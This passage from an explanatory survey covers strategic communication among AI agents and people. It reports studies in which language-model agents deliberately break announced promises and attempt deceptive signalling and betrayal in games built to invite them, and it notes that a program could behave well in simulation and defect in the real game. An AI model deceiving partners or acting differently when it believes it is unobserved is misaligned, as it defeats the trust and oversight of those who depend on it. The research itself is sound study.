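Shi and colleagues also used the private plans to check whether agents had intended to break their word. In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90 percent of the breaches already appeared in the plan. GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game was an exception, at 4.5 percent. The researchers call a breach premeditated if it appears in the plan, but they caution that the plan is also text produced by the model and may not reflect how it reached its decision. The procedure may also have raised the figure, because the researchers asked for the intended action and the intended announcement separately, told the agents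 to maximise their own outcomes, and showed each agent its plan again before the final choice.

Honesty sometimes increased without any gain in cooperation. When GPT and Claude played the restaurant game together, about 90 percent of their first announcements were false. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced that they would order the expensive meal. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, while their payoffs stayed at 2.00. They had become easier to predict, but they still ordered the expensive meals, which left everyone worse off than cheaper ones would have.

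### Games built to invite betrayal

The six games were standard ones, chosen before anyone knew how the models would behave. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) instead presents a system that takes a description of a behaviour and generates or alters games to make that behaviour useful. It may, for instance, give a player a trusting partner who relies on verbal promises.

The players were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8 Max Prime, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, all told to play to win. Claude was excluded because it refused too often. A language model, supplemented by automatic checks, judged whether a player had attempted the behaviour.

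| Behaviour | Scenarios | Average rate of attempts | Increase over matched unaltered games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception: keeping up a false belief over several turns | 31 | 54.8% | 5.9 points (−4.5 to 17.6) |
| Betrayal: breaking a cooperative arrangement for advantage | 38 | 49.7% | 9.4 points (−15.2 to 31.9) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. Both include zero, so the matched games don't establish that the alterations made deception or betrayal more common in general. Only 12 deception scenarios and eight betrayal scenarios had a suitable match.

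A single change to the game could still have a large effect. In a five-round game about contributing to a shared fund, the researchers made the other players raise their contributions whenever the tested model had contributed generously twice. This let the model profit by appearing generous first and holding back later. It attempted deceptive signalling in 8 of 12 games, up from 2 of 12 before the change.

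The researchers designed the scenarios to give the models an opportunity to deceive, so the attempt rates don't estimate how often these models deceive in ordinary use. The rates also include attempts that failed, many because the model couldn't keep up the false story over several turns.

### Giving away a private goal

An agent can lose by revealing true information to a partner who has a reason to use that information against it, even if the agent neither lies nor believes a lie.

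*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in simulated households, mostly in groups of two or three. Each agent knows things that the others don't, can enter only certain rooms and can send only a few messages. In half of the 300 tasks, the agents have only a shared goal. In the other half, each agent also has private goals, which don't directly conflict with the shared goal but compete with it for turns and messages. Another agent may be able to block these private goals.

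The researchers ran each task three times with seven models. The table gives the share of attempts that completed the task:

| Model | Standard, shared goal only | Standard, with private goals | Hard, shared goal only | Hard, with private goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 53.0% | 22.2% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Gemini-Flash | 43.9% | 40.7% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.2% | 13.0% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
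| O3 | 13.6% | 11.1% | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.6% | 11.1% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 7.6% | 9.3% |

Private goals clearly lowered Gemini-Pro's results on the standard tasks. Most of the other differences are small compared with their margins of error, so the results don't show that mixed motives always make these tasks harder. No model completed any hard task in all three runs. Low scores were likely because the researchers had generated the hard tasks mainly from examples that current models failed.

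The models often had more information about their partners than their actions suggested. On hard tasks with private goals, Gemini-Pro correctly answered 66.7 percent of the questions about what information another agent had, but completed only 5.6 percent of the tasks.

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. When agents had only a shared goal, failures usually happened because a useful fact never reached the partner who needed it. In one case, an agent named the right cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one.

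Private goals caused a different problem. Some agents announced theirs at once, which made it easy for partners to block or undo them. Others pursued their own goals so early that they spoiled the shared plan. The researchers give examples of these failures but don't count them separately. In one example, an agent announced that it would put a fridge into a state that conflicted with another agent's goals, and then did so, without considering how its teammates would respond.

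Agents could solve part of the problem by telling their partners everything. The researchers accepted a task only after checking that agents could complete it when they all knew every secret. But an agent with a private goal has a reason to reveal less. Its partner may need to know which cabinet to use, but not what the agent wants done with the fridge.

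## Ways to coordinate while revealing less

An agent with a private goal often needs to share some information with its partner, but rarely all of it. For example, two people choosing where to meet have to find out which place each prefers, but they may not want to reveal how strongly they prefer it, since a partner could use that against them.

Heller and Kuzmics (2022), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, studied two players who each choose Left or Right. Each player has a number u between 0 and 1 that only he knows. He gets u if both choose Right, 1 − u if both choose Left, and 0 otherwise. A player with a u of 0.9 strongly prefers Right, while one with a u of 0.55 only slightly prefers it. The players might be pedestrians trying to pass each other, or two firms deciding which region each will have to itself. They send each other messages simultaneously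 before they choose.

### Why strong preferences are hard to report

The players' total payoff would be highest if they chose Right whenever their two numbers added up to more than 1. Suppose they follow this rule and every number is equally likely. A player whose number is 0.6 gets Right 60 percent of the time if he reports honestly, for an average payoff of 0.52. If he claims that his number is 1, he always gets Right and a payoff of 0.6. If his partner's number is 0.1, the exaggeration lowers the partner's payoff by 0.8. Everyone who prefers Right has the same reason to claim a 1, so the claim reveals only that a player prefers Right.

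Heller and Kuzmics asked what players can achieve if they are free to go on talking. They call an equilibrium communication-proof if, after the messages, no further round of talk could lead to another equilibrium that is better for someone and worse for nobody. They proved that the communication-proof equilibria are exactly those with three properties:

- The players never miss each other.
- If both prefer the same option, they choose it.
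- Their messages reveal which option they prefer, but not how strongly.

If the players might fail to meet, both could do better by talking again and agreeing on a rule that ensures they meet. Once they are sure to meet, a message can change only the odds of Left and Right. Everyone who prefers Right, however slightly, will send whatever message makes Right most likely, so players with strong and weak preferences send the same message. If two players who prefer Left were about to choose Right, they could agree to switch if both turned out to prefer Left.

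The players also need a rule for when they disagree. They can always choose Left, always choose Right, or use a jointly controlled lottery like the one for Holmes and Moriarty. If the rule is always Left, honesty is safe even for a player who speaks first, because they choose Right only if both ask for it. The lottery is fairer, but it fails if one player speaks first.

Keeping the strength of preferences secret has a drawback. In an example from Heller and Kuzmics, each player's number is equally likely to be close to 0.1, just below 0.5, just above 0.5 or close to 0.9.

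| What the players do | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Say nothing, and each follow his own preference | 0.35 |
| Say nothing, and always choose the same option | 0.50 |
| Reveal only which option they prefer | 0.60 |
| Also reveal how strongly, at the risk of missing each other | 0.63 |
| Choose the best option for the pair, with both numbers known | 0.65 |

In the equilibrium that earns 0.63, a player who claims a strong preference gets his way against a moderate opponent. When both players claim strong but opposite preferences, they end up in different places about a third of the time. That risk keeps moderate players from exaggerating. But the equilibrium isn't communication-proof, because two players who are about to end up in different places would rather talk again and toss a coin. If players expect this, a strong claim no longer carries risk, and moderate players start to exaggerate.

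One objection is that players might sustain such an equilibrium by punishing anyone who suggests talking again. Heller and Kuzmics reply that two rational players would see that the punishment helps neither of them. They add that in a large population, people would gradually stop punishing proposals that hardly anyone makes. The reply is convincing for two people who are free to talk, but less so for organisations whose rules forbid reopening a decision.

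The method needs no outsider, and players gain nothing by talking longer, unlike in the job interview. But if a player's favourite option is also the riskier one, as in the stag hunt, players may still choose different options in a communication-proof equilibrium. With more than two options, Heller and Kuzmics could prove only part of the result.

Limited communication can also help players coordinate at the expense of people outside the agreement. In a series of US radio spectrum auctions in 1997, firms colluded by using the last digits of their bids to signal which regions they wanted. Heller and Kuzmics point out that one binary message from each firm is enough for collusion, which they consider a further argument against letting competitors communicate even briefly.

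### Private recommendations

Players can reveal even less to each other if they have a mediator. In a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974, the mediator draws a pair of actions from a known probability distribution and tells each player only his own action. As Hartline explains, obeying must be each player's best choice, given what he can infer from his own recommendation about the other player's.

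Take Chicken again. Each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. The mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both swerve, only A swerves, or only B swerves.

| Recommendation | Chance that the other driver was told to swerve | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 1 | 4 | 3 |
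| Swerve | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 |

Both drivers obey, they never crash, and each averages 3, compared with 2.67 if they randomise independently. With these payoffs, they could also average 3 by publicly tossing a coin to decide who swerves. Private recommendations become more valuable if swerving alone is worse. If a lone swerver gets 1 instead of 2, each driver averages 2 by randomising independently, 2.5 with the public coin and 2.67 with the mediator.

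The extra gain comes from the times when both drivers swerve, and it depends on secrecy. A driver who knew that the other had also been told to swerve would go straight. So if the drivers compared recommendations, or the mediator's draw leaked, the arrangement would fail.

The drivers must also trust the mediator to draw honestly. A mediator who favoured A could always tell A to go straight and B to swerve, and B would not notice in a single game. In the version where a lone swerver gets 2, B would get 2 instead of an average of 3. A malicious mediator could tell both to go straight, and they would crash because each would think the other was swerving. A driver told to swerve keeps his safe payoff of 2 whatever the mediator does, but one told to go straight could lose all of it if the mediator is dishonest.

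That trust may be misplaced. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites work by Akbarpour and Li showing that many standard auction designs are unworkable when auctioneers can profit from what they learn and nothing binds them to the rules.

Hartline notes that in a two-player zero-sum game, correlated equilibria are no different from ordinary ones, so a mediator would not help. In other games, players can sometimes reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. If two learning algorithms both keep their swap regret low, the record of their joint moves approaches a correlated equilibrium. But neither algorithm controls which one, and it may not be the one a mediator would have picked.

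### When a mediator beats direct talk

The drivers in Chicken had no private information before the mediator spoke, but a mediator can also help an expert who knows a fact reveal less than the whole truth. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) compares this use of a mediator with direct conversation of any length.

If the listener has only two possible actions, a mediator can't raise either person's best equilibrium payoff. Whatever the fact is, the expert wants one action or the other. Suppose that, on average, the listener also prefers the first action in the cases where the expert wants it, and the second in the cases where he wants that. Then the expert can ask for the action he wants, and the listener does best to agree. Otherwise, her action can't depend on the fact in any equilibrium, with or without a mediator.

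In a two-action example from Arieli and colleagues, a mediator sometimes brings about an outcome that is worthless to both players but valuable to an outsider. Direct talk between the players would never lead to that outcome, so players who accept a mediator should ask who else gains from the advice.

With three actions, both players can benefit. In the example from Arieli and colleagues, three facts are equally likely, and only the expert knows which is true. The expert's payoff is listed first.

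| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Fact 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Fact 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

If the expert always told the truth and the listener believed him, she would choose her favourite action and he would get nothing, so he would lie. Without information, she can only guess, and each gets 1/3 on average.

The expert reports the fact privately to a mediator, who tosses a coin and recommends either the expert's favourite action or the listener's, without saying whose it is. A listener who hears "action 2" knows that the fact is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Action 2 gives her an even chance of a payoff of 1, and she can't do better by switching. The expert also gets a payoff of 1 half the time, and no lie would raise that. Each averages 1/2, and Arieli and colleagues proved that no direct conversation gives either of them as much.

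The mediator protects the expert by hiding the result of the coin toss. If the listener found out that the recommendation was the expert's favourite, she would infer his secret and switch to her own favourite. The expert has to trust the mediator with the whole secret, which he would never tell the listener. The unreliable carrier pigeon gave him similar protection without requiring him to trust a third party with the secret.

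Arieli and colleagues report that if at least three informed advisers talk to the listener, conversation among them can achieve whatever a mediator could.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

A mediator controls how much of a secret is revealed. A player can instead reveal the whole secret, but only to someone who has already given up the means of exploiting it. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) with two countries on the verge of war, here called North and South. They derive the conditions under which the countries fight in an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), and the numbers below satisfy those conditions.

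North offers South a share of a territory worth 1. If South refuses, they go to war, which reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes the whole territory. South wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Only South knows its army's strength, and North believes the army is strong with probability 1/4. South's expected payoff from war is 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak.

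North's best offer is 0.2. A weak South accepts it and a strong South fights, so North gets 0.65 on average. Offering 0.6 would always prevent war but leave North with only 0.4.

A strong South could avoid the war by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. North doesn't attack the weak point now because it might be in either of two places, and North would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Suppose North would gain 0.10 from a successful attack and South would lose 0.15.

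| What a strong South does | South's payoff | North's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the inspectors out and fights | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Admits them without conditions | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Admits them only if North is bound to offer a strong South 0.65 and not to attack the weak point | 0.65 | 0.35 |

If North is also bound to offer a weak South the usual 0.20, its average rises from 0.65 to about 0.69, and South never does worse than before.

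South needs the conditions only because inspectors can't check its army without also finding its weak point. If they could, a strong South would always let them in, and North would conclude from a refusal that South was weak. But *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) found that being able to prove a fact isn't always an advantage, because in some equilibria a person who can present evidence does worse than she would with none.

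### How the devices work

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's general model, each player submits a device, which could be a computer program. It fixes what the player will disclose, to whom, and what he will do, all depending on the devices that the others submit. The equilibrium works as follows:

1. The players have a set of agreed devices in mind, and each device checks whether the others match it.
2. If they all match, the players disclose their secrets to one another and carry out the agreed actions.
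3. If one player's device is different, the others withhold their secrets from him. They share them among themselves and choose the actions that hold his expected payoff as low as possible.

They withhold their secrets from the offender because he might otherwise use them to escape the punishment. To state the theorem, let $x_j(t_j)$ be what player j expects from the agreement when his private fact is $t_j$. Let τ be the others' punishment, which can depend on their own secrets but not on his, and let $a_j$ be his reply to it. The agreement is an equilibrium if, for each player, there is a punishment such that, whatever his private fact,

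$$x_j(t_j)\;\ge\;\max_{a_j}\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_j(a_j,\tau)\,\big|\,t_j\big].$$

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that an achievable set of payoffs can be an equilibrium if and only if every player expects at least as much from the agreement as he would get as an outcast. Efficient outcomes, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, are therefore possible even when private information would normally rule them out.

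The theorem assumes that players can't lie, so it doesn't address how to give them a reason to be honest. A weak South would want to pass for a strong one, but the inspectors would see that it was weak. In Heller and Kuzmics's game, players who could prove how much they cared could agree to choose the best option for the pair and average 0.65 instead of 0.60. But it is hard to see what an inspector could examine to verify their preferences.

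Commitments must also be credible. In a well-known example by Tennenholtz (2004), two programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. Neither side can gain by submitting a different program. But these programs also defect against a program that would have cooperated for slightly different reasons or with slightly different code.

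DiGiovanni and Clifton's own program is more tolerant because it judges other programs by what they do. It runs them to see whether they would disclose and cooperate, and then does the same. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever, so each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, using a shared random signal so that they do it together. This makes them slightly exploitable. If M is the largest payoff in the game, a cheat can gain at most

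$$M\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right),$$

which is about 2 percent of M when ε is 0.01. The programs also mustn't be able to tell whether they are running in a simulation, or a cheat could behave well there and defect in the real game.

Players who commit by letting each other read their code don't have to trust a mediator, but each has to be sure that the code it reads really governs the other's behaviour. *Conditional Recall* points out that such commitments become unreliable when a player can't inspect all of the code, or when the other player can change it after the inspection. The code may also contain the secret it is supposed to protect.

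DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest letting copies of the programs read each other inside a sealed box, which reports only their decisions and deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. The players would have to trust the box. They wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency the scheme requires, and that separately developed AI agents might be unable to understand each other's commitments.

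### Commitments as threats

The device that binds North not to attack could also bind South to fight unless South gets what it wants. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts Schelling's 1956 argument that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat and benefit the player who makes it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's equilibria rest on threats of this kind, and the results can be lopsided. In their example, South receives a share equal to its chance of winning the war, which is 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. The two sides avoid war, but with the numbers used here North would average 0.60, less than the 0.65 it averaged when neither side could commit to anything. North accepts this because South's device will otherwise reject every offer, and war with a South of unknown strength is worth only 0.50 to North. Without the device, the threat would not be credible, since a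 weak South would rather take a little over 0.2 than fight.

Under the theorem, no threat can push North's equilibrium payoff below 0.50, the lowest South could force on it anyway. But this holds only if the two sides' commitment devices are compatible. If North commits to offering at most 0.6 and a strong South commits to accepting nothing below 0.7, they end up in the war that both had hoped to avoid by committing.

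Stubbornness can help a player even when the players only talk. Heller and Kuzmics considered a version of their game in which a few players always choose Left or always choose Right. Only one of the communication-proof equilibria with their three properties then survives. If three quarters of the stubborn players insist on Left, ordinary players who disagree settle on Left three quarters of the time. Players who mildly prefer Left therefore benefit from the stubborn players on their side, and have some reason to be glad if others think they are stubborn too.

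More transparency doesn't necessarily help. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a finding by Kovarik and colleagues that agents who can simulate each other at a cost may start to cooperate if distrust was the only obstacle. In other games, simulation makes new threats possible and leaves the players worse off.

The same paper mentions a partial remedy by Oesterheld and Conitzer called a safe Pareto improvement, which restricts commitments in a way that is guaranteed not to harm anyone. For example, North and South might tell their negotiators to bargain exactly as before, but to settle any clash of demands by a procedure that harms both sides less than war. If the negotiators do bargain as before, neither country can end up worse off. A clash would do less damage, but if South's threat works, North still ends up with 0.60.
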